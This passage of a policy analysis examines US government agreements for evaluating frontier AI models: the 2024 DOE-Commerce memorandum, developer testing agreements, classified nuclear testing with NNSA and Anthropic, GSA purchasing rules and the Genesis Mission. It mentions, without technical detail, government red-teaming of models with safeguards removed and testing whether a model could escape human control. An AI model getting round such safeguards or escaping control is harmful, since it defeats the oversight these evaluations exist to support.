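The October directive set better deadlines while it was in force. The center had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. DOE also had 180 days to carry out its first nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model, and had to finish within 30 days of receiving the model. Both had to report their findings to the president at least once a year, but the White House did not require them to report to Congress. The departments could have copied some of these deadlines into their own agreement, where they would have outlasted the directive.

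### The revoked order behind the text

The phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in the memorandum's title comes from the title of Executive Order 14110, and several tasks come from the order too. The wording on differential privacy is almost identical in both. The joint work on testbeds follows the order's instruction to NIST on testing environments. The order gave NIST 270 days for this, until 26 July 2024. Richmond signed four days before that date and Locascio almost four weeks after it, so the deadline may explain the timing.

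The memorandum's background clause wrongly states that the order directed the Secretary of Energy to fund a research network on privacy. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gives that task to the director of the National Science Foundation, in collaboration with the Secretary of Energy. The error was harmless because no task in clause 5 depends on it.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, 2025). Three days later, he signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the first. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind, as appropriate, any action that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI.

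The revocation did not affect the memorandum's legal basis, which was in older statutes, but the review was a separate risk. A reviewer could reasonably have treated the memorandum as an action taken under the order, since its background clause describes the order at length. However, national security was one of the new policy's aims, and tests for nuclear and biological threats easily fit that aim. Commerce's plan to evaluate effects on "society" would have been harder to defend to an administration that objected to "engineered social agendas" in AI.

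The memorandum is probably still in effect on paper, since neither department seems to have announced an amendment or a termination. Digital Policy Alert's *NIST-DOE memorandum of understanding on advanced artificial intelligence models*, an entry in an online policy tracker, gives 30 October 2024, the day of the announcement, as the date of adoption and lists no later event. In August 2026, Bennet (2026), in *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*, described the 2024 agreement in the present tense. The NIST release that Bennet was covering does not mention that agreement, but the release is about a different subject, the use of AI for scientific research. This is not strong evidence, because either department can withdraw by writing to the other and does not have to tell the public.

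### Choices for a successor

The quickest option is to renew the existing text in writing, but this would keep its gaps and a background clause about a revoked order. If the departments write a new memorandum, they need to decide what leading an evaluation means. They could split the role into jobs such as choosing the tests, running them, deciding what can leave a classified system, and informing the company. For unclassified chemical and biological tests, Commerce could choose the tests and talk to the company while DOE's laboratories run them, which is close to the present wording. DOE is the natural lead for classified tests because it has the facilities and the cleared scientists, but Commerce could have the right to suggest tests.

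Classified cyber tests are harder to assign, because DOE and Commerce cannot give the NSA a task by signing an agreement with each other. They could invite the NSA to sign as well, but then a third agency's lawyers would have to review every amendment. Or they could leave these tests to the agencies in charge under the June 2026 order and specify only how NIST's advice and DOE's computers would support them. A future president may revoke that order too, so any reference to it belongs in the background clause or an annex, where the rest of the agreement does not depend on it.

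An annex is also the best place for a timetable, since the coordinators could revise it without going back to the officials who signed. It might state that Commerce intends to tell DOE within five working days of a company offering a model, and that DOE intends to return an unclassified summary within 30 days of getting access. The verb can stay as weak as it is now, because a date is enough to show both coordinators when something is late.

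The drafters should take particular care over loss of control. It is on Commerce's list in the 2024 memorandum, but the center's current description of its work focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. If a new agreement copied that description, neither department would be explicitly assigned to test whether a model could escape human control, and the task might disappear without anyone deciding to drop it.

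The memorandum also expires seven months after the next presidential inauguration, when some of the officials who would have to sign a renewal may not yet be in their jobs. The departments could avoid this problem by renewing in 2028 or by choosing an expiry date in the middle of a presidential term.

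## Bringing models, experts and classified facilities together

Even when two agencies have agreed who leads a test, they still need the model, experts who can judge its answers, and a computer those experts are allowed to use. Each depends on a different document, only one of which is the 2024 memorandum between DOE and Commerce.

The table shows the steps of a joint evaluation of a new model's knowledge of chemical weapons, with an unclassified part and a classified part. The developer offers the model 30 days before the planned release. The number of days for each step is invented.

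| Step | Governing document | What can block it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company offers the model | Company testing agreement | The company has not signed, or holds this model back | 0 |
| The center agrees terms for the test | Company testing agreement, plus any confidentiality agreement | Trade secrets | 7 |
| Experts from other agencies join | 2024 memorandum or taskforce arrangements; laboratory operating contracts | Clearances, need to know, other duties | 5 |
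| Engineers install the model on a classified system | Security rules of the system's owner | No approval for the system, or the company refuses to supply a copy | 8 |
| The team waits for computer time, then runs the test | DOE's existing procedures | The queue | 6 + 5 |
| Results go to the company and to cleared officials | Company testing agreement; 2024 memorandum; classification rules | Secrecy on either side | 7 |

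The steps take 38 days, so the results arrive eight days after the release. If the agencies had settled the terms, the list of experts and the computer time in advance, the steps would take only 20 days, and the developer would have ten days before the release to fix any problems they found.

### How the center gets a model

NIST announced the first two company testing agreements, MOUs with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each would give the center access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The center and the companies also planned joint research on how to measure models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The center planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Participation was still voluntary in September 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

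The announcements do not include the texts of the agreements, but NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in slides that this kind of MOU gives the center "privileged access" to models before and after release, a confidential exchange of evaluation results, and a waiver of the company's terms of service. Evaluators need the waiver because they have to try to break a model's safeguards, which a developer's terms normally forbid. The slides, dated 27 March 2026, list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA." That could mean three companies, although NIST had announced only two such agreements by then, or three kinds of partner.

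On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, or red-teaming, with NIST. Microsoft announced a parallel agreement with the British institute on the same day.

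By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not say how many involved another agency or a classified system. Many probably needed neither, because the center also runs automated tests of general skills such as mathematics and software engineering.

Tom's Hardware concluded that every major US developer of frontier models was now taking part, but it did not count Meta. Seven weeks later, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models. The center cannot test a developer's unreleased models until the developer agrees, regardless of any commitments between DOE and Commerce.

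### Testing with the safeguards off

Developers frequently give the center models with reduced safeguards or none. When a commercial model refuses a question about nerve agents, testers learn about its safeguards but not whether it could have answered. Anyone who later gets around the safeguards will have access to any dangerous knowledge the model has, so the government needs to test both the safeguards and the underlying knowledge.

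Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the unusually deep access the company gave trusted government testers. It supplied versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, and internal documents on how the safeguards worked and where they had failed before. The testers could also see the scores from its classifiers, which are AI systems that sort conversations into harmful and harmless. During critical phases, the two sides were in daily contact.

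A company has good reason to limit who gets this kind of access. Thieves could do more damage with an unprotected model than with the commercial version, and the internal documents would help anyone who wanted to attack the commercial version.

### Why access does not pass from one agency to another

A testing agreement permits certain people to use a model for certain purposes. If the company waives its terms of service only for the center's staff, an NSA analyst who attacks the same model from her own account may be violating those terms. The May 2026 agreements partly solve this problem by letting evaluators from across the government participate. But NIST describes this as participation in the center's evaluations, not as a right for each agency to obtain the model and test it alone.

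Trade secrets are another obstacle. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The Act does not clearly cover national laboratory scientists who work for a contractor, so a developer may want them to sign a separate confidentiality agreement. Better technology might reduce how much each side has to reveal. Edwards (2026) mentions in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the center partnered with OpenMined in March 2026 to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

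Companies also care about what an agency might do with the results. NIST cannot regulate AI developers, but other parts of the government can restrict their exports, buy their products or stop buying them. A developer might welcome the center's help in finding a weakness but be reluctant to let purchasing officers read about it.

According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, outlined a six-month phaseout of the government's use of Anthropic's tools. By early May, however, Anthropic had renegotiated its testing agreement with the center, and the center kept its access to the company's models. The Pentagon belongs to the taskforce through which the center works with outside evaluators, but that membership alone would not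 entitle Pentagon experts to work on an Anthropic model.

The NSA has a separate route to some models because the June 2026 order asks developers for early access to those with advanced cyber capabilities (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

### Experts and the TRAINS Taskforce

The center finds much of its outside expertise through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST announced the group on 20 November 2024, with the center as chair. Its members develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, jointly assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

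The March 2026 slides list essentially the founding members, from Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May, however, NIST counted more than ten agencies, without naming them. Several agencies may have joined that spring, or NIST may have counted bodies such as CISA separately from their parent departments.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of the ten national laboratories on the taskforce. Its two representatives were Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja expected the taskforce to give experts a chance to evaluate models before deployment. Battelle, a nonprofit company, runs the laboratory for DOE, so work on a joint evaluation has to fit Battelle's operating contract. If the work is not DOE's own, DOE would normally have to approve it as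 a project for another agency.

The taskforce is more flexible than a memorandum between two agencies. New members can join without amending a signed agreement, and the center can bring several agencies into the same test. Ten agencies would need 45 separate memoranda for each to have one with every other. But NIST's announcement does not specify which member leads on which threat. It says each member "will lend" expertise and resources, but does not commit any of them to a particular amount of staff or computer time. The 2024 memorandum does assign some of the leads and names a coordinator in each department.

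The taskforce may therefore be enough if the center wants a toxicologist to read a test plan next week. For three months of her time, or a large block of time on a supercomputer, the center needs a firmer commitment from the agency that supplies it, in either a memorandum or a funded order.

NIST originally presented the taskforce as a way to carry out the October 2024 directive that Trump later rescinded. By March 2026, the slides linked the group's work to the AI Action Plan instead. A standing group can change its official purpose this easily because its members do not have to agree on a new text.

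### Moving the test to a classified system

The unclassified part of the chemistry test can run on ordinary computers, for example through the developer's servers, but the classified part needs people and machines approved for classified work.

President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 sets three conditions for access to classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a clearance. The person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for official work. Because of this last condition, called need to know, a missile expert with a top secret clearance has no automatic right to see a list of questions about nerve agents. A new clearance can take months, so if a test must finish in 30 days, the center can realistically use only people who already have one.

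Nuclear weapons information has even tighter rules. The Atomic Energy Act puts it in a separate category, Restricted Data, for which DOE has its own clearances. The definition does not depend on who produced the information, so if a model correctly described part of a weapon's design, its answer could be classified. Detailed questions would also reveal what the government considers sensitive. Testers therefore can't simply type them into a commercial chatbot.

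Classified testing requires a copy of the model on a secure system. In April 2024, NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear knowledge, which Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. A developer without such a partnership would probably need more time.

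NIST's May 2026 release says that the new agreements "support testing in classified environments," but does not explain who supplies the computer, who pays for it or whether the company's engineers may enter the classified facility. If the computer belongs to DOE, the center has to wait for time on it. An annex to a new memorandum could reserve a few days of computer time for the center each quarter, and DOE could give that time to other users if there were no model to test.

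### Getting results back

Unclassified results can go directly to the developer. Anthropic reported that government testers found a range of weaknesses in its safeguards, before and after release. One discovery led the company to restructure the safeguards rather than fix a single fault. NIST also credits the center's work with security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The center and the companies all have an interest in describing the work as a success, but Anthropic's account is more believable because a company gains little by admitting that outsiders broke its defenses.

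The center writes reports and briefings on AI for other government officials, and the taskforce aims to distribute findings to national security agencies for use in their own work. A company should find out which agencies those are before it signs. The list of readers may also be growing. In November 2026, ABC News cited two unnamed former officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others expected it to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The public now sees less because the center has stopped publishing its reports.

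Classified results are harder to return to engineers, who need to know what to fix. If a model gets nine out of ten secret questions wrong, NNSA cannot tell an engineer without a clearance which answer was right, because that would reveal the secret.

### The nuclear work of NNSA and Anthropic

NNSA and Anthropic worked around this problem with a pilot program, which ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that was already public. Anthropic did not disclose what the tests found. But Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that on 21 August 2025 the company announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

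NNSA first used its testing to write a list of warning signs, at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier. Because Anthropic could not share its users' private conversations and NNSA could not share its secrets, Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts generated from examples that NNSA supplied. It sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then made corrections and repeated the process.

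In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These are the company's own figures, and they imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, which would leave only about 80 harmless prompts. That is too few to rule out false alarms, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of getting all 80 right. Among real users, most of whom presumably ask about nuclear topics for innocent reasons, that error rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

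Once Anthropic began using the classifier on a share of Claude's real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well but gave no error rate for real conversations.

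Little of this duplicated the center's work. Writing the list required knowledge of nuclear weapons and the authority to decide which parts of that knowledge were safe to share, and the center has neither. NNSA had also started four months before the center signed its agreement with Anthropic, and the later memorandum between DOE and Commerce did not prevent NNSA's work.

Negotiating with each agency separately duplicates work. Anthropic had to arrange access with NNSA and then separately with the center. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. If all five companies with testing agreements negotiated separately with both agencies, they would need ten sets of terms, but they would need only five if the center's agreements also covered NNSA. The center could then handle access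 while NNSA ran the nuclear tests and discussed them directly with each company's engineers.

### A chemistry test for any model

Scale AI built its DualChem benchmark, which came out in October 2026, with the center under a CRADA. The government can use it to test many companies' models, whereas the safeguard that NNSA and Anthropic built was only for Anthropic's. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, but Scale wanted to see how models handle ambiguous ones. The company expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit. Scale's researchers found no such pattern, according to FedScoop.

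Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but outsiders cannot easily check the questions. Scale also has a commercial interest in building more such tests for the government. A CRADA can give the center a good set of questions but not access to the models, so the center still needs the developer's permission to find out how an unreleased model would answer them without its safeguards.

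## The 2026 memoranda on government purchasing and on AI for science

The center can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, but the government has more bargaining power over products it pays for. The center's MOU with GSA, which NIST announced in March 2026, covers those products. NIST's MOU with DOE's Office of Science followed in August and covers the use of AI for research. Neither announcement mentions tests for nuclear, chemical or biological threats, the main subject of the 2024 memorandum.

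### What GSA brings

GSA launched USAi in August 2025. According to FedScoop, agencies could initially use models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not xAI. GSA called the platform an "evaluation suite" because agencies are supposed to use it to compare models before they buy. FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions* describes a dashboard that shows how well a model performs in particular uses and how likely it is to disclose information it shouldn't. After choosing a model, an agency can buy it through OneGov, GSA's program of government-wide discounts.

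GSA also handles much of the paperwork. Before an agency can use a new system, it normally needs a security approval called an authority to operate, which can take months. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reported that Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture work, called this kind of task "boring work" that GSA does once for everyone.

USAi was free for its first year. Since 1 September 2026, agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of the models they use, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi* (2026). GSA had announced the change in its fiscal 2027 budget and wants the fees to cover its costs. The fees could lead a small agency to skip comparing models and buy whichever one its staff already know.

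The center can write a test of how well a model summarizes documents, but GSA's partner agencies have the documents and the people who know what a good summary looks like.

### What the center brings

GSA expects the center to provide tools and guidance for evaluating advanced models, choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and running hands-on tests in federal workflows. GSA and the center also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST divides these resources into guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards.

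In the center's agreements with companies, "before deployment" means before the developer releases a model to the public, but in the GSA agreement it means before an agency starts using a product. Millions of people may already be using the product by then.

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants a model to summarize letters from veterans and tests two models on 50 letters. Its staff judge 48 of the first model's summaries accurate and 45 of the second's. That gap could easily be luck. With 500 letters and scores of 480 and 450, luck would be very unlikely to explain the gap. Deciding how many letters to use, how to pick them and how to grade the summaries is routine for a measurement agency but much less so for a purchasing office.

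The department would also want to repeat the test after buying the first model. A model's performance can decline as its data or its users' needs change, which engineers call drift. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told FedScoop that GSA had not recommended how often agencies should check for drift, because general advice that ignored the specific use would be "kind of a platitude." The center's tools could help an agency decide how often to check. If the model's score fell from 480 to 440, the department would know it had a problem and could show the decline by comparing the two results.

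None of this would show whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. A model can be excellent at summarizing letters and still contain dangerous information, so the GSA agreement does not replace the evaluations that DOE and Commerce planned in 2024.

### How a test can affect a company that never signed the MOU

The MOU creates no duties for AI companies. But if agencies use the center's methods to decide what to buy, a company that wants to sell to them has a reason to do well on those tests.

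That reason became stronger in October 2026. Until then, OpenAI had charged each agency $1 a year, so it lost almost no revenue if an agency stopped using ChatGPT. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that under the new deal, agencies pay half the standard price for what they use, with no minimum spend. An agency that gets a bad test result can therefore move its work to another model without a penalty, and OpenAI loses the income.

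OpenAI says that more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* (2026) reports 3.5 million federal users. That number probably covers all the AI tools sold through OneGov, as it does in FedScoop's report on the same announcement.

A purchasing decision only affects what an agency buys next. An agency needs rights under its contract to test a product it already uses or to stop using it, and GSA was drafting those rights at the same time. It issued a draft contract clause on 6 March 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), twelve days before the MOU was announced. After two rounds of comments, GSA issued the final version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause applies when GSA buys a product in which a large language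 model is a material feature and the model receives or produces government data.

Several of its terms would be useful to anyone applying the center's methods:

- The government may run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content," and other factors it chooses. It may also suspend use of the model at any time, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.
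- The contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model's answers more biased or less accurate, or weakens its safeguards.
- If the system works in steps, for example by searching for documents first, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. An agency could use these records to find out where an error came from.
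- The contractor may not train its models on government data without express permission. This should also keep an agency's test questions out of the next model's training data.
- The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An agency that tests a product's safeguards would therefore probably not need the waiver that the center gets from developers.

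In the letters example, the contractor might update its model and decide that the change was too small to report. The department could rerun its 500 letters, find that the score had dropped, and suspend the model under the contract. The center's method would then have affected the outcome despite having no legal force.

The MOU and the clause are still only loosely connected. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* noted that the announcement of the MOU did not mention the draft clause, and Will's account of the final clause does not mention any test from the center. An agency has the right to assess a model, but it could use its own method or not assess the model at all.

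The clause already uses two older NIST publications. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a provision that requires contractors to pass some of their duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. The provision uses an appendix to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to define which kinds of work count. The clause's definition of open-source components relies on NIST's catalog of security controls. The framework is generally voluntary for industry, but a contractor that accepts the clause must follow the definition drawn from it. GSA could cite one of the center's test methods in the same way, but only if the center published a stable version, because contractors can hardly agree to follow a method they have not read. A method that the center shares privately can still guide a purchase.

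GSA can also withdraw the clause fairly easily, because it is a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from GSA's published purchasing regulations. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) calls it a final rule, but GSA has only promised a formal rulemaking later. The clause does not automatically cover existing contracts, though contracting officers can add it to them. GSA planned to start adding it to its Schedule contracts, a large catalog of pre-negotiated deals, on 6 November 2026.

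### Purchasing guidance and politics

Some of the federal guidance on buying AI predates the MOU. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI in April 2025. GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, takes its definition of "American AI Systems" from that memorandum. A July 2025 executive order also requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles."

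That requirement could be awkward for the center. GSA removed most references to the principles from the final clause, but contractors must still supply related documentation and testing methods on request. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

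A measurement office has the same difficulty, since it cannot measure what nobody has defined. FedScoop could not tell from the March announcement whether the joint evaluations would test for ideological bias, and GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about the scoring criteria or whether GSA would publish the results. If the center helped score models for ideology, companies might doubt its other tests too. The MOU could limit the center's role to performance and security, where it has expertise.

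The government can also drop a supplier for reasons unrelated to test results. NDTV Profit reported that GSA moved to take Anthropic off its central AI platform after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, but reversed this when a judge in California issued a preliminary injunction. By September 2026 the judge had ruled that the administration must lift its ban on federal agencies using Anthropic's AI, while a second lawsuit was still pending in Washington. The government's power as a customer therefore has legal limits, and an agency's decision to drop a supplier would probably be easier to defend in court if the supplier had scored poorly on a published test.

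### The Genesis Mission agreement

NIST's other new partner, the Office of Science, funds much of DOE's basic research. The two signed their MOU as part of the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports more than 15 participating agencies and roughly $5 billion in research investments. The program has 33 official challenges, up from 26, and a shared computing and data platform called the American Science Cloud.

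Under the MOU, NIST and the Office of Science plan to coordinate their work in areas including biotechnology, quantum science, and materials design and discovery. NIST also named two of its own projects that will support the mission, both two-year efforts with the nonprofit MITRE Corporation. One uses AI agents and robotics in manufacturing, starting with drones, and aims to increase drone production tenfold. The other develops AI agents that detect cyberattacks on power grids, water plants and other critical infrastructure, and repair the damage.

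The announcement does not mention safety testing of AI models. The closest project is the one on cybersecurity, whose researchers will evaluate AI agents, according to GovCIO Media. They want to know whether the agents can protect a power grid, which is a different question from whether a model could help someone attack one. An agent with permission to change a grid's software could also cause a blackout by mistake, so a careful evaluation would cover that risk.

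The overlap in biotechnology is more important. An AI system that helps scientists design useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin. The 2024 memorandum covers evaluations for biological threats, so DOE and Commerce could use it to test a model from the Genesis Mission. NIST's announcement does not mention this possibility, the center, or the 2024 memorandum.

The August agreement most likely adds to the 2024 memorandum without replacing it. The two agreements cover different subjects, and the Office of Science is only one part of DOE, with no authority over NNSA, which also signed in 2024. Bennet treated the earlier agreement as a separate collaboration.

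Work under the two agreements may still compete for the same staff and computers. DOE and its laboratories lead 87 Genesis Mission projects, and the first funding round gave 342 organizations access to the American Science Cloud. Unless the center has reserved time on DOE's computers, other work, such as a fusion simulation, could delay an urgent test.

### The three agreements side by side

| | DOE and Commerce, 2024 | The center and GSA, March 2026 | NIST and Office of Science, August 2026 |
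|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether advanced models are dangerous | Find out whether AI products work well and securely for agencies | Use AI to speed up research |
| Parties | DOE, including NNSA; Commerce, through NIST | The center; GSA | NIST; DOE's Office of Science |
| Planned outputs | Evaluations, shared results, testbeds, privacy tools | Test methods, guidelines, checklists, tools for measuring performance | Coordinated research in biotechnology, quantum science and materials |
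| Openness | Full text public; some results classified | Announcements, but apparently no public text | Announcement that does not reproduce the text |

GSA and the center chose the easiest scope to manage. They need no classified facilities, the products are already on sale, and outsiders can read a checklist and agencies can use it. The 2024 memorandum covers much more serious risks, but it depends on secret knowledge and on developers' cooperation. The Office of Science agreement has the broadest scientific scope and the least to do with safety.

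The announcements of the two newer agreements leave out most of what a drafter would want to know, including the legal authorities, the length of the agreements, the names of coordinators and the terms for leaving. They also don't specify who pays for the center's work, whether GSA has to use the center's methods, or who decides what to publish.

For AI companies, the most important question is what information the center may pass to GSA. NIST says that the GSA partnership builds on the center's work with those companies, which may not want purchasing officers to see weaknesses found in confidential testing. The GSA agreement may already prohibit sharing such findings. If it doesn't, the parties could add a sentence barring the center from giving GSA a company's confidential test results without the company's consent.

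## What older federal memoranda show about coordination

The three AI memoranda are recent, and outsiders know little about the two newest. Federal agencies have signed hundreds of others, on subjects from food safety to financial regulation, according to *Agreements Between Agencies with Related Regulatory Responsibilities* (2025), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). ACUS is an independent agency that studies how federal agencies work and recommends improvements. Auditors have examined a few of the older memoranda.

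An auditor can judge a memorandum by its text, by what the agencies did after signing it, or by whether the public is better off than it would have been without it. The last test matters most but is the hardest to apply, which is why much of the published evidence is about the text.

### Eight questions to ask of a document

Since 2005, GAO, Congress's auditor, has kept a checklist for joint work between agencies. The current version, in *Government Performance Management* (2023), has eight practices. The table rephrases each practice as a question and gives GAO's example of agencies that followed or neglected it.

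| Practice | Question for the reader | GAO's example |
|---|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | What should be different in a year, and in five years? | Agencies promoting alternatives to radioactive materials in medicine and industry had no agreed goals, so they risked working at cross purposes. |
| Ensure accountability | How will anyone find out whether the work is on schedule? | The Department of Agriculture put the takeover of a biodefense laboratory into its managers' performance standards, and the transfer was on track. |
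| Bridge organizational cultures | Do both sides mean the same thing by the main terms? | DOE's 16 nuclear cleanup sites had different ideas of what counts as "research and development," so headquarters could not be sure their reports were consistent. |
| Identify and sustain leadership | Who is in charge, and who takes over when that person leaves? | The first COVID-19 vaccinations fell short of expectations, and GAO called for clearer federal leadership. |
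| Clarify roles and responsibilities | Who does each task, and how do the parties make decisions? | Three departments carrying out a 2014 jobs law set up a group of top officials, a coordinating committee and nine working groups. |
| Include relevant participants | Is anyone missing whose help the work needs? | Officials at six agencies that work on cyber diplomacy did not know about the State Department's plan for a new cyber bureau. |
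| Leverage resources and information | Who supplies the staff, money and data, and does the law allow it? | Agencies that fund food aid could not easily see one another's planned spending. |
| Develop and update written agreements | When will the parties review the text? | The State and Commerce departments had a way to update their 2021 memorandum, but not the instructions for one of their joint programs. |

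The last example concerns a memorandum, but the others are about joint work in general. GAO does not think that every joint project needs a formal document. It argues for written agreements mainly because they help new officials continue the work when their predecessors leave.

The specialists GAO interviewed recommended aiming for small, early successes because these build trust and momentum. GAO also suggests pilot projects, which reveal problems while little money is at stake, and an inventory of what each agency could contribute. Two agencies planning a series of AI evaluations could run one test on one model and list their available experts and computers before promising anything larger.

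Even earlier, agencies can ask whether a memorandum is the right tool. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2012) describes alternatives, including a coordinator appointed by the president, a shared building and an interagency task force. Agencies often combine several tools, as the center does with its memoranda and the TRAINS Taskforce. The right choice depends partly on the purpose. A task force may be enough for sharing information, but two agencies that need to work on the same equipment every day might do better in the same building.

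ACUS's Recommendation 2026-7, adopted on 11 June and printed in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026), gives drafters a more specific list than GAO's practices. It covers much of the same ground but also calls for a procedure for resolving disputes, measures of progress, and either an end date or a commitment to regular reviews. It says that one official should have primary responsibility for managing the agreement, and that each agency should keep a collection of its agreements so that staff can find them. ACUS wrote the recommendation for agencies that regulate, and NIST does not regulate AI companies, so it applies to the AI memoranda only by analogy, though most of it would suit them.

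### Cell-cultured meat

In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) signed an agreement on meat that companies grow from animal cells. Both agencies had a claim to the product, since it starts as a cell culture and ends as food. They divided the work at harvest, when a company takes the grown cells out of the tank. According to the agreement on the FDA's website, the FDA oversees the cells until harvest. It then helps transfer oversight to the USDA and provides the information the USDA needs to decide whether the cells can go into products that carry the USDA's mark of inspection.

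GAO audited this arrangement a year later. According to GAO's *Cell-Cultured Meat*, the auditors reviewed scientific literature, agency documents and public comments, visited several companies, and compared the agencies' work with leading practices. GAO's *Food Safety* (2020), which summarizes the audit, reports that the agencies had not followed all of these practices. According to the FDA Law Blog's *GAO report on Safety of Cell-Cultured Meat; Many Questions About Technology Remain*, GAO wanted, among other things, specific outcomes and a way to monitor progress toward them. In the GAO podcast *Oversight of Cell-Cultured Meat* (2020), GAO's Steve Morris added that the agencies could do more to clarify their roles.

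The agreement also left out seafood, except catfish. The two agencies had reportedly decided between themselves that only one of them would regulate other seafood, so no handover was necessary. But a company planning to grow salmon could not have learned that from the agreement, and new staff at the agencies might not have kept to the understanding.

The FDA and USDA partly accepted the recommendation to build more of the practices into their agreement. They were willing to include the practices in a more detailed agreement later, which GAO said would also be acceptable. They fully accepted four other recommendations.

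GAO found gaps in a plan, which are less serious than a food safety failure. No cell-cultured meat was on sale in the United States at the time, so the agencies had not yet used the handover at harvest for a product on the market. By June 2023 both agencies had cleared the first cell-cultured chicken for sale, so the agreement was good enough to get a product through. That does not show how much time or trouble a better text would have saved.

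In a joint AI evaluation, the equivalent of harvest is when one agency passes a model or a set of results to another. Drafters should decide in advance what counts as a handover and what information has to come with it.

### Agreements that did better, and one that had to be redone

The State and Commerce departments help American companies win business abroad, and in 2021 they signed a memorandum on how to do it together. GAO found in 2022 that this memorandum met its criteria for written agreements. The memorandum recorded the departments' decisions on leadership, resources and roles, and included a method for updating the text.

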